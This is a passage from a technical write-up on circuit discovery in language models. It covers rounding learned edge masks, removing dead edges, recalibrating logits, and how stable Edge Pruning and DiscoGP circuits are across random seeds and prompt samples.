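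Mean matching gives the circuit the same density that the relaxed model had on average. In Gerlach's construction it would keep the right number of edges, ten of the 1,000, provided the program breaks ties somehow. But it drops useful edges when the size penalty has pushed their gates below one. If 1,000 useful gates are all near 0.8 and the rest are at zero, mean matching keeps 800 edges and drops 200 that the task needs, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps them all. Mean matching can also keep too many edges when many gates have tiny values. If thousands of nearly shut gates sum to 107, as in the earlier example, it adds 107 edges to the circuit.

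Another option is top-k, which keeps the $k$ highest gates for a size $k$ chosen in advance. This is the natural rule for comparing methods, because a comparison at different sizes is hard to interpret. It says nothing about whether $k$ edges are enough. (With hard concrete gates, the ranking should use the parameter $\theta$, because the noise-free values of the most important edges are all tied at one.)

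Gao and colleagues set a target task loss of 0.15 instead of a target size, and search by bisection for the $k$ at which the circuit reaches it. If the best three of the ten gates gave a loss of 0.40, the best four 0.22 and the best five 0.13, their rule would keep five. Bisection needs only about 15 tests even for a ranking of 32,491 edges, but it assumes that the loss falls steadily as the circuit grows. Some attention heads interfere with the task, and adding one can raise the loss, so it is worth testing a few sizes on either side of the answer.

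Gao and colleagues found that the resulting size sometimes differs substantially from the size at the end of training, though they give no figures. This is probably because training settles wherever the task loss and the size penalty balance, which needn't be at a loss of 0.15. Fractional gate values can't be the reason, since the gates are already zero or one in the forward pass. The circuit size in a training log may therefore be quite different from the size of the circuit the researcher goes on to study.

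When the rules disagree, a plot of the circuit's loss against $k$ is more useful than any single threshold, because each rule corresponds to one point on that curve.

### Gates that no threshold can separate

If the three middle gates of the example were 0.4 each instead of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, the average would still be 0.4 and the target under mean matching would still be four edges, but no threshold would give four. The circuit would have three edges with a threshold just above 0.4 and six with one just below. A top-k routine would still return four edges, but it would choose among the tied gates by something irrelevant, such as the order of the edges in memory.

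Rounding damages the circuit when edges come in interchangeable pairs. Suppose there are 500 pairs and all 1,000 gates are near 0.4, so that mean matching keeps 400 of them. If the gates differ only randomly, about 240 pairs correctly keep one edge, about 80 keep both, and about 180 lose both, along with whatever function they served. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other.

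Rounding the gates one at a time can break such ties, because each decision takes the earlier ones into account. Gerlach describes one version, the method of conditional expectations from the theory of randomized algorithms. It treats each gate's value as its probability of being open. For each gate in turn, it computes the average loss with the gate open and with it shut, while the undecided gates vary at random, and picks the setting with the lower average.

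When two interchangeable gates each have a mask value of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.4, the average loss is 0.96 with the first gate open and 0.76 with it shut, so rounding shuts it. The loss is then 0.4 with the second gate open and 1 with it shut, so rounding opens it, which gives the best circuit. If the averages are exact, the final loss is never higher than the average loss of circuits drawn at random from the mask.

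Computing exact averages is infeasible for thousands of gates, but a researcher could round the clear cases with a threshold and apply the method only to the ambiguous ones. With 300 ambiguous gates and 20 random draws for each of a gate's two options, this takes 12,000 runs of the model, roughly as much computation as one Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small if the batches are the same size.

An estimate that takes less computation multiplies the slope of the loss at a gate by the distance rounding would move the gate. Gerlach tested the equivalent score on image classifiers by fixing one neuron at a time to its preferred function. Across layers and two architectures, the score's rank correlation with the actual change in loss was between 0.58 and 0.99, compared with only 0.02 to 0.45 for entropy, which measures how undecided a neuron is. So a gate's apparent ambiguity may be a poor predictor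 of how much harm rounding it does.

The score worked because these changes were tiny. When Gerlach used it to choose a function for each neuron, the chosen changes were often large, and the score's predictions for large changes were unreliable. A circuit gate at 0.5 is far from both 0 and 1, so it is safer to run the model with the gate open and again with it shut than to rely on the score.

The mask can also be rounded in stages, which lets the remaining gates adapt to each decision. In Gerlach's two smaller networks, fixing neurons gradually during training gave 66.3% and 60.8% accuracy, compared with 64.6% and 59.3% for rounding everything at the end. Fixing all neurons at once partway through training did about as well as fixing them gradually, so the order of the decisions seems to matter less than continuing to train after them.

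### Removing disconnected edges

Rounding can leave edges that no longer lead to the output. Suppose the gates at 0.6 and 0.45 in the ten-gate example belong to two consecutive edges on one path. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first edge and cuts the second, so the first now ends at a node with no outgoing edges.

He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *DiNTS*, faced the same problem when searching for network architectures for 3D medical images. They trace the discretization gap to fractional values and to rules about which connections can coexist. In their search, a node is invalid if it has an input but no output, or an output but no input. They add a training loss that discourages such nodes, then use a shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable valid network.

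A simpler method is enough for a circuit, because dead edges don't affect the outputs. An edge is live if it lies on a path from the input to the output. One traversal forward from the input and one backward from the output are enough to find all the live edges, and the rest can be removed.

Whether this changes the circuit's outputs depends on the ablation. Edges into a node that nothing reads never matter, so deleting them is always safe. Edges out of a node with no remaining inputs are more delicate:

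- Under interchange ablation, such a node receives only corrupted activations and so produces exactly its corrupted output. Its outgoing edges carry the same value whether the circuit keeps them or not, and deleting them changes nothing.
- Under zero ablation, the node can still produce a constant from its bias terms. Deleting its outgoing edges removes that constant.
- Under mean ablation, the node computes its response to average inputs, which generally differs from its average response.

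The last two require another test of the circuit after the cleanup. Attention heads complicate this because they have separate query, key and value inputs. Under interchange ablation, a head with query and key edges but no value edges still affects the output, because the clean prompt determines where it attends. Under zero ablation, that head has the same value vector at every position, so its query and key edges have no effect on the output.

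Dead edges can distort the reported size considerably. In Edge Pruning, shutting the node gate of a last-layer head in GPT-2 small can leave up to 432 incoming edges dead while their own gates are still open. Dead edges can also distort comparisons between circuits. When Bhaskar and colleagues compare their circuits with ones found by hand, they count a node as included if the circuit keeps any edge that touches it, so a single dead edge can add a node that does nothing.

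Counting the dead edges before deleting them is useful because a large number means that rounding has probably cut paths the relaxed model was using. In that case, restoring a missing link may be better than deleting the rest of the path.

### Recalibrating the output

A rounded circuit can give the right answers with the wrong confidence, so Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits. In a task with two possible answers, this replaces the logit difference $d$ between them with $a\,d + b$.

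The scale $a$ changes only the confidence. Suppose a circuit always gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, but only by 0.5. Its accuracy is 100%, yet its loss is 0.47, far above the target of 0.15. Multiplying the logits by 4 lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing any answers.

The shift $b$ is more powerful. The earlier circuit favours "he" by 2.5 after male names and by 0.5 after female names, so it is right half the time. Subtracting 1.5 turns these values into 1 and −1, and accuracy rises to 100%. The circuit carried the relevant information, but it couldn't do the task until the shift supplied a constant that the removed parts may have provided in the full model.

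Gao and colleagues leave open whether the repair is principled. The answer depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. There is a good case for the scale if the aim is to find the components that distinguish the answers. If the circuit is claimed to reproduce the full model's probabilities, the scale is an extra component and the circuit's description should include it. Reporting the loss before and after recalibration lets readers judge whether the repair is justified.

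The nested-bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues finished by hand shows how to test whether rescaling is legitimate. They could leave out the last MLP if they rescaled an earlier signal. To check that the MLP was redundant, they replaced its contribution in the unpruned model with a linear function. The loss on general Python code rose by 0.00006 per token, compared with 0.00027 when they set the contribution to zero. They did the same for an attention layer that seemed only to amplify an earlier one, and the loss rose by 0.0007 with the linear function and 0.004 with zero. In both cases the linear function avoided about four fifths of the increase in loss, so most of what the removed part did was simple scaling.

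### Testing the rounded circuit

The threshold, the cleanup and the recalibration can all overfit, because each may use data to make a choice. The test should therefore come after all three and use prompts that none of them used. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. For IOI, they instead used 200 examples for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. The validation set should be used to choose a threshold or fit a scale.

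The steps, in order, are to round the mask, remove the dead edges, recalibrate if necessary and retest. The test should use the ablation that the claim about the circuit depends on. For example, if the claim is that the circuit works alone, the test should set everything else to zero, even if training used corrupted activations.

A paper should report the relaxed model's score alongside the circuit's, on the same test prompts. Measuring the relaxed score takes one extra evaluation and makes a bad result much easier to diagnose. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor De Cao and colleagues publish both scores, so the size of the gap in their experiments is unknown.

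Suppose the circuit's KL divergence is 0.60. If the relaxed model's is also about 0.60, the problem comes from training or the size target, not from rounding. If the relaxed model reaches 0.20, the curve of loss against circuit size $k$ helps explain the gap. A sharp drop just past the chosen size means the threshold was too strict. A curve that stays high until the circuit is several times larger points to a bad ranking, perhaps because of tied gates, or to a relaxed model that relied on fractional values. If a single scale factor on the logits removes most of the difference, the circuit's predictions have mainly become less confident.

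Bhaskar and colleagues also test each edge in the finished circuit by removing it once from the circuit and once from the full model, then comparing the effects on the KL divergence. In four circuits with 1.2% to 3.6% of the model's edges, every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges had a small effect on the circuit and none on the full model, possibly because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. They recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model where possible.

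## How much the circuit depends on the random seed and starting values

Even a circuit that passes every test after rounding can be one of many that the same program could have produced. Repeating the run with a new random seed changes the gates' starting values, the noise in every gate draw and usually the order of the training examples. The second circuit may match the first in score and size but have largely different edges.

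We therefore need to check the stability of the score, the size and the chosen edges separately. A stable score means that the method works reliably, but a stable size may only mean that the program enforces a size target. The claim that particular heads and connections carry out the task depends on the stability of the edges.

### Twelve seeds of Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 seeds for each of three tasks. They aimed for a sparsity of 97.5% on IOI, 99% on greater-than and 97% on the choice between "he" and "she". Sparsity hardly varied across seeds, which is unsurprising because the multipliers push every run towards the same target. KL divergence also hardly varied, so no seed led to a much worse circuit.

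They also compared the edges of all 66 pairs of circuits on each task using the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Most values were between 0.5 and 0.7.

An IoU of 0.6 is easy to misread as 60% agreement. For two circuits of equal size, the share of its edges that each has in common with the other is

$$\frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}},$$

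so 0.6 means that they share 75% of their edges. The range from 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to 67% to 82%. At 97.5% sparsity, a circuit in GPT-2 small has about 812 edges, so two circuits with an IoU of 0.6 have 609 edges in common and 203 each that the other lacks. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant.

A difference in size also lowers the IoU. If a 500-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one, the IoU is 0.5. When sizes differ, it helps to also report the fraction of the smaller circuit's edges that are in the larger one.

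### Comparing overlap with chance

Two circuits with $a$ and $b$ edges, drawn at random from a graph with $n$ edges, share $ab/n$ edges on average. For two circuits of 812 edges in GPT-2 small, that is about 20 edges, or an IoU of 0.013. The two circuits in the example above share 609 edges, 30 times as many.

This baseline is too low because Edge Pruning's node gates remove whole components. Two runs that keep the same nodes would share more edges than the baseline predicts, even if their edges were picked at random from those remaining. With the node target for IOI, about 28% of nodes stay, which leaves roughly 9,100 candidate edges. Two random circuits of 812 edges would then share about 72. Circuits from different seeds share far more than that, so they have connections in common beyond what shared components would explain.

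Two very sparse circuits can overlap far more than expected by chance even when their agreement is modest. Bhaskar and colleagues found two CodeLlama-13B circuits for Boolean expressions, one using prompts with an instruction and the other using prompts with worked examples. The circuits share 653 edges, more than 1,600 times the 0.4 expected by chance, but their IoU is only 0.35.

They infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. To judge this, we would also want the overlap between two runs with the same kind of prompt but different seeds. If that IoU were about 0.35, the change of prompt would explain none of the difference, whereas if it were 0.7, the change would explain a lot of it. This baseline would take a lot of compute, since each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, but without it we can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the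 seed.

### Twenty runs of DiscoGP

Chen and colleagues found much less agreement between runs of DiscoGP, which sets removed edges to zero and trains on the task's answer. They repeated the search 20 times for each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, first changing only the seed. On IOI, the circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 6,560 appeared in at least one.

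The scores were very stable, with a lowest accuracy of 99.7%. Circuit size varied more, from 805 to 1,132 edges. The first two circuits had 897 and 971 edges and shared 292 of them. That is about 31% of each circuit, or an IoU of 18.5%, whereas 27 shared edges would be expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues call the ratio of 20 to 6,560, or 0.3%, the mutual IoU. It isn't comparable with the pairwise values from Edge Pruning, because adding runs can only shrink the intersection and grow the union. An edge that each run includes with a probability of 0.9 has only a 12% chance of appearing in all twenty, so a tiny intersection is compatible with many edges being fairly stable.

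The union of the twenty circuits, however, is less than half as large as expected by chance, since twenty random circuits of this size would together cover about 15,000 edges. The union was also levelling off. Of the 805 edges in the last circuit, 723 (90%) had already appeared in an earlier one, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The runs seem to combine edges from a limited pool in different ways, with each edge in that pool appearing in three of the twenty circuits on average.

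Only the seed changed between Chen and colleagues' runs, so randomness in the search determined which circuit came out. The runs show that high accuracy and small size together don't single out one set of edges. Chen and colleagues argue that random initialization or an unstable search can't explain the vanishing intersection, because every run gives a good circuit. But an unstable search can also give a good circuit every time if many different circuits score well.

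### Penalizing overlap with earlier circuits

To find circuits that differ more, Chen and colleagues add a penalty on reusing edges. Let $R$ be the set of edges in an earlier circuit and $\theta_e$ the parameter of the gate on edge $e$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(\theta_e),$$

which is the expected number of reused edges divided by the number of edges in the graph. DiscoGP's size term is the same sum taken over all edges. If the two terms have weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_s$, a new edge therefore costs $\lambda_s/n$ and a reused one costs $(\lambda_s + \lambda_o)/n$. Training still keeps an old edge if it's worth the higher price.

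On IOI this led to two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both reach 100% accuracy but have an IoU of just 4.1%. The table compares runs with and without the penalty on IOI, on BLiMP (a test of grammatical knowledge) and on completing a Python function's documentation. The last column gives the IoU of one reported pair of circuits.

| Task | Overlap penalty | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 runs | Edges in any run | IoU of one pair |
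|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | No | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 | 18.5% |
| IOI | Yes | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 | 4.1% |
| BLiMP | No | 852 | 97.26% | 50 | 4,858 | 26.4% |
| BLiMP | Yes | 759 | 96.11% | 37 | 5,289 | 5.1% |
| Docstring | No | 1,101 | 99.61% | 39 | 6,719 | 21.3% |
| Docstring | Yes | 1,000 | 99.04% | 18 | 7,314 | 11.0% |

The 4.1% IoU is an extreme value. In the series of twenty IOI runs with the penalty, the first two circuits share 213 of their 1,654 combined edges, an IoU of 12.9%. Two good circuits can differ as much as the 4.1% pair, but the seed-only runs are a better guide to the usual difference.

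Chen and colleagues say that an overlap of 4.1% is close to chance, but it is about twice what chance would give. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, an IoU of 1.9%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 edges. The actual pair shares 96. The excess of about 50 edges is more than seven standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The claim is fair if it means that the circuits have little in common. It doesn't hold even loosely for the docstring task, where the overlap of 11% is about seven times what chance would give.

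The two IOI circuits overlap much more in nodes than in edges, with a node IoU of 64.2%. Most of the node overlap is due to how many nodes each circuit uses. One uses 67.7% of all nodes and the other 73.0%, so randomly chosen sets of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 54%.

### How the loss affects agreement

The results for the two methods differ in more than the seeds, because Edge Pruning and DiscoGP have different losses, gates, ablations and ways of controlling size. Chen and colleagues isolated one of these by running Edge Pruning with its usual KL divergence and then with DiscoGP's task-specific loss. They report the lowest IoU among all pairs of circuits:

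| Task | Loss | Lowest pairwise IoU | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI | Task-specific | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Docstring | Task-specific | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

The minimum of 0.34 doesn't contradict the range of 0.5 to 0.7 in the 12-seed test. A minimum is lower than a typical value, and these IOI circuits are smaller than the earlier ones, which had 812 edges.

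A small example shows why the loss could matter this much. Suppose two edges both raise the score of "Mary", but one also raises "the" and the other also raises "him". Under a task-specific loss, either edge may be enough to favour the right name, so the size penalty removes the other, and different seeds can keep different edges. Under the KL divergence, matching the full model requires both edges, so every successful run keeps them.

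Chen and colleagues think the difference arises because matching the whole vocabulary makes training keep edges that preserve the model's general output rather than the computation for the task. In their view, the method therefore only seems stable. The docstring results support the claim about edges, because the KL circuits have almost twice as many edges and still do the task much worse.

The stability across seeds is real, even if some of the shared edges have nothing to do with names. The agreement is on which edges reproduce the model's whole output, a more demanding problem than finding edges that pick the right name, and one that probably has fewer solutions. A researcher could find out which shared edges are involved with names by removing each one from the full model and measuring the change in the logit difference between the two names.

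The task-specific runs also vary less than an IoU of 0.064 suggests, and look like variations on a few routes through the model. Together, the IOI circuits use 644 edges, and 35 of them appear in every circuit. The least similar pair, with an IoU of 0.064, must share at least those 35, so the two circuits together contain at least about 550 edges. All the other runs can add only about 100 more, so at least two thirds of the edges in any other circuit of average size must also appear in one or both of those two.

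### Why runs disagree

Different seeds could produce different circuits because the optimizer gets stuck in poor local minima, because the model has real redundancy, or because the objective doesn't determine a single circuit. More than one of these causes may apply in the same experiment, but each implies different results that a researcher can test for.

If poor local minima cause the differences between runs, some runs should have a higher total loss than others, and the best runs should agree more than the rest. A fair comparison uses the total loss, including the size term, on the same prompts. In the DiscoGP runs on IOI, accuracy is too close to 100% to separate good runs from bad ones, but the circuit sizes suggest that the search was imperfect. One run reached 100% accuracy with 805 edges, while another reached 99.8% with 1,132, so the larger circuit probably contains unnecessary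 edges.

Chen and colleagues mention that the extra edges may be noise, which could account for much of the disagreement between runs. For example, two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 300 have an IoU of 0.18. If 600 of the unshared edges in each circuit do nothing, removing them leaves two circuits of 400 edges that still share 300, and the IoU rises to 0.6. One could test this by deleting every edge whose removal doesn't noticeably change the circuit's loss, rechecking the loss as edges are removed, and then recomputing the overlap. If the search is at fault, a longer schedule should also increase the overlap between runs.

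Real redundancy means that the full model contains several routes that can each do the task. GPT-2 small has some redundancy in its backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that their different circuits are all active in normal operation. But running a circuit with everything else set to zero only tests whether it can do the task alone. It doesn't show whether the full model relies on that circuit.

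Their own measurements are evidence against the strongest form of redundancy, in which the two circuits with the 4.1% overlap (A and B) are independent mechanisms and removing one should leave the other working. Removing A from the full model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, close to chance, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. Removing B lowers it to 45.8%, although 92% of A remains.

The 96 shared edges may explain this, because removing either circuit also removes them, and DiscoGP's completeness term rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. A better test is to remove only the 1,062 edges unique to A, which leaves B complete, and then do the reverse. If accuracy stays high both times, the model has two routes that share some edges but can otherwise substitute for each other. If accuracy falls when A's unique edges are removed, B does the task in isolation but not alongside the model's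 other edges, and calling it a second mechanism of the full model would be misleading.

The remaining explanation is that the objective doesn't contain enough information to choose between circuits. Researchers can test this by scoring all the circuits on something the loss didn't measure, such as the probabilities of other words, reworded prompts or a different ablation. Circuits that tied in training may score differently on these tests. Retraining with a stricter loss should then increase the overlap between circuits, as the KL divergence does in Edge Pruning.

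Chen and colleagues prove that low-overlap circuits exist, which helps show when an objective is too loose. They treat a circuit's effect on the output as a sum of small contributions, one per edge, and round the possible outputs to a grid. If there are more circuits than grid cells, two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same output. With an even larger surplus of circuits, the two can also share few edges.

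The guarantee depends on how many numbers the circuits have to match. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges and we tolerate errors as large as the biggest effect of any single edge. Each number then needs about 2,000 grid cells, which adds about 3.3 digits to the total count of cells. The count of possible circuits of this size has a little over 1,900 digits, so the guarantee holds only up to nearly 590 numbers, for example one logit difference on each of 590 prompts. Matching the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens on even one prompt far exceeds that limit.

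This calculation is generous because the proof counts only whole heads and MLPs as removable parts, which gives far fewer circuits. It also assumes that the effects of edges add up. Past the limit, the counting argument no longer guarantees that different circuits with the same output exist, though they still may, and the DiscoGP experiments suggest that they often do. The argument supports using more prompts and matching more of the output to narrow down the choice of circuit.

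### Starting values and gate noise

In Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, changing the seed changes both the starting values and the gate noise, though researchers often describe it as a change of initialization. Varying each while holding the other fixed would show which matters more.

In Edge Pruning, differences between runs probably come from the gate noise rather than the starting values. Bhaskar and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.8, so the first full-sized step moves a parameter by about 0.8. That step outweighs starting differences of a few hundredths, and its direction depends on which gates the first random draw opened. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same starting differences would last much longer.

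Noise in the starting values is useful because it can break ties between interchangeable gates, but the part of the circuit it decides is arbitrary. A larger starting spread separates the gates sooner but also makes the final choice depend more on values unrelated to the task, so it isn't clearly better.

Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but no less arbitrary. ACDC has no random gates, but its result still depends on the order in which it visits the heads within each layer. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, using interchange ablation on IOI, only 174 edges appeared in every run, about half of an average circuit. The usual order follows the numbering of the heads, which has no meaning, so the circuit it reproduces is one of many that ACDC could return.

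### Warm starts from attribution scores

A warm start replaces arbitrary starting values with an estimate of each edge's importance. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses edge attribution patching to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. The cut-off is set low so that edges with a small individual effect but an important joint effect have a chance of being kept.

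On IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, combining attribution patching with Edge Pruning reduced the running time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds. The KL divergence was 0.188, compared with 0.190 for ordinary Edge Pruning. The combined method also kept four heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. Attribution patching missed some of these heads when used alone to find a sparse circuit.

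The warm start saved almost half the time with no visible loss of faithfulness, but Gu and colleagues tested it on only one task and one model, with a cut-off they hadn't yet tuned. They measured speed and quality but not overlap between seeds, so we can't tell whether warm starts make the chosen edges more stable.

Circuits found from different seeds would very likely overlap more with a warm start, but part of the increase would come from choosing among fewer edges. Two random circuits of 1,000 edges share about 31 if they can use the whole graph. If the first stage leaves 5,000 candidates, they share about 200, and the chance IoU rises from 0.016 to 0.11. Any comparison of overlap with and without a warm start should therefore calculate chance overlap from the number of candidates available in each case.

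Higher agreement could also come from an error that all the runs share. Attribution patching estimates each edge's effect while the rest of the model is intact, so it can give a backup head a score near zero. If the first stage discards that head, no run can select it, and the runs' agreement on leaving it out isn't evidence that it's unimportant. Using the scores only to set the starting values would keep every edge available. It also helps to run a few seeds from ordinary starting values, to check whether the warm start misses equally good circuits outside the candidate set.

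### New seeds and new data

Changing the seed tests how much the result depends on the optimization, but not whether another set of prompts for the same task would have given the same circuit. Recent studies of attribution methods concentrate on the second question.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, each sampled with replacement and as large as the original dataset. They repeated the circuit search on each sample, using a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. The IoU between circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. These experiments used no learned mask, so the disagreement came from the data.

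In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. When the effect is estimated with ordinary attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 200 prompts gives a standard error of about 7% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong edge, but among thousands of edges, many will lie within 7% of the cut-off, and these can move in or out of the circuit with each new sample of prompts.

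Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data couldn't single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability, but small samples and inaccurate scores can also cause it. More data or better estimates would reduce the instability in those cases, but they wouldn't single out one circuit if several were equally good.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean IoU is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size have an IoU of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. The standard is hard to apply to very small circuits, because replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit already lowers the IoU to 0.75. When they tried different settings on an instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges. Those circuits also gave a different answer from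 the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is little evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

A better attribution score can reduce some of the variation due to data without any change to the model. The usual score gives equal weight to the gradients at every point between the corrupted and clean prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weight each gradient by how much the edge's activation changes at that point. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits found with the new score overlapped at least as much as those found with the usual one, and were similarly faithful.

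Circuits still differ between prompts, even with better estimates. Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between groups. A mask trained on both groups has to work for both, so its edges may depend on the mix of sentences in the training set.

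This seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found a mean IoU of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, well above the figure for bootstrap samples. But they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so their average leaves out the task on which Wu and colleagues saw the clean split. They also found one circuit per dataset instead of one per prompt, and averaging over many prompts can hide such groups.

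These studies tested attribution scores, and a learned mask may respond differently to new data. A researcher could measure this with no more runs than the 12-seed test by drawing four training sets and training three seeds on each. Of the 66 pairs of circuits, 12 would share a training set and differ in the seed, and 54 would come from different training sets. If the mean IoU is 0.6 for the first group and 0.58 for the second, the choice of prompts hardly matters. If it drops from 0.6 to 0.35, the circuit depends heavily on the particular prompts, which training more seeds on one training set would not reveal.

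For tasks such as IOI, where a program generates the prompts, fresh samples are better than bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample of 200 prompts contains only about 127 different ones, so a mask can overfit more easily. Each training set should contain the same mixture of templates, and templates should be compared separately, so that the effect of a change in wording isn't mistaken for sampling noise.

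## Combining several runs by restarts, intersections and votes

After training a mask with several seeds, a researcher can keep the best circuit or merge all the circuits into a new one. Keeping the best protects against runs that fail by chance. Merging is meant to separate the edges that the task needs from those that a single run happened to pick, but it is riskier because the merged circuit was not tested during training.

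### Restarts

If each run gives a good circuit with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs contain at least one good circuit with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If each run has a probability $p = 0.3$ of being good, five runs include at least one good run 83% of the time, and nine runs do so 96% of the time. For Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, nine runs take less than seven hours on one GPU.

Restarting only works if the failures are due to chance. If the size penalty is so strong that every starting point collapses, new seeds will fail in the same way. If each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, ten runs in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time, so after ten failures it makes more sense to change the settings than the seed.

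The gain from restarts depends on how much the runs vary. DiscoGP's 20 runs on IOI were all nearly perfect, so restarts could add almost no accuracy, though picking the smallest accurate circuit would save almost a fifth of the edges. The variation is larger on one of the grammar tasks, in which the model should continue "Broccoli astounds this unemployed" with "child" and not "children". Chen and colleagues' 20 runs on this task averaged 95% accuracy, but the worst reached only 84%, and someone who trains a single mask can't tell whether it came from a good run or a bad one.

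Picking the best run inflates its score. Suppose each circuit is right on 90% of prompts and the circuits make independent mistakes. On 200 validation prompts, the best of five will score about 92.5% on average, and the best of twenty about 94%. In practice, circuits for the same task tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The remedy is to choose the run on validation data and report its score on test data that wasn't used to choose it. Reporting the number of runs and the median score also helps, because a reader who repeats the method once should expect the median.

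Runs should be compared at equal circuit size or on the total loss, since otherwise the largest circuit has an advantage. If several runs are about equally good, there is no more reason to think the best run's edges are the right ones than those of the other runs. Restarts help with optimization, but they can't determine which of several good circuits the model uses.

### What each merging rule keeps

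An intersection keeps the edges found in every run, a union keeps those found in at least one run, and a majority vote keeps those found in more than half. The table gives the chance that each rule keeps an edge after twenty independent runs.

| Chance that one run includes the edge | Intersection (all 20) | Majority vote (at least 11) | Union (at least 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | 64% |
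| 30% | about 0 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 76% | about 100% |
| 90% | 12% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 99% | 82% | about 100% | about 100% |

A strict intersection loses most edges that appear in 90% of runs, and it loses more with every run added. A union can keep too many edges. The union of DiscoGP's twenty IOI circuits covers a fifth of the whole graph, and many of its edges may have appeared by chance in a single run. A majority vote is much less sensitive to the number of runs.

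All three rules treat each edge separately, which causes problems when edges can replace each other. If two edges do the same job and each run keeps one of them at random, the intersection of twenty runs almost certainly contains neither, although either one would be enough. A vote over an odd number of runs keeps exactly one of the two. But if each run keeps one of three such edges at random, a vote over twenty runs keeps none of them 89% of the time.

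Votes can also break paths. Suppose two of five runs use edge $s$ followed by edge $a$, two use $s$ followed by $b$, and the last uses $t$ followed by $c$. Only $s$ has a majority, so the vote keeps $s$ but neither of the edges that follow it.

A merged circuit is therefore a new circuit, and the high scores of the original runs don't carry over to it. It needs the same processing and testing as any other circuit, including the removal of dead edges and a test on fresh prompts. Using the union as a set of candidates for another training run is less risky, because the optimizer can then choose edges that work together. The caution about warm starts also applies, since the new run can't find any edge that all the earlier runs missed.

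Inclusion frequencies are worth reporting even if the runs are not merged, but estimates from twenty runs are rough. For an edge found in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 68% to 99%.

### The 11-edge and three-edge circuits

The intersections that Chen and colleagues tested work surprisingly well, given how much an intersection can lose. They started from the series of DiscoGP runs on IOI with the overlap penalty. The next table shows how many edges all the circuits so far share, with and without that penalty.

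| Number of runs | Shared edges, new seeds only | Shared edges, with overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 213 |
| 5 | 64 | 41 |
| 10 | 32 | 25 |
| 15 | 28 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 |

Without the penalty, 20 of the 32 edges shared by the first ten circuits also appeared in all of the next ten. This is about the loss expected if each run includes such an edge about 95% of the time. With the penalty, the number of shared edges reaches 11 at the sixteenth run and stays there. These 11 edges seem to be a real core of what DiscoGP finds, since training kept them despite the penalty.

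Before testing an intersection, Chen and colleagues delete every edge that doesn't lie on a path from the input to the output. The 11-edge circuit is over 90% accurate with everything else set to zero. The circuits it came from average 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, so about 1% of their edges account for most of their performance.

Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to search exhaustively. The search found a circuit of just three edges that still picks the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a single path:

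- from the input to the MLP in layer 0, the model's first layer;
- from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10;
- from that head to the output.

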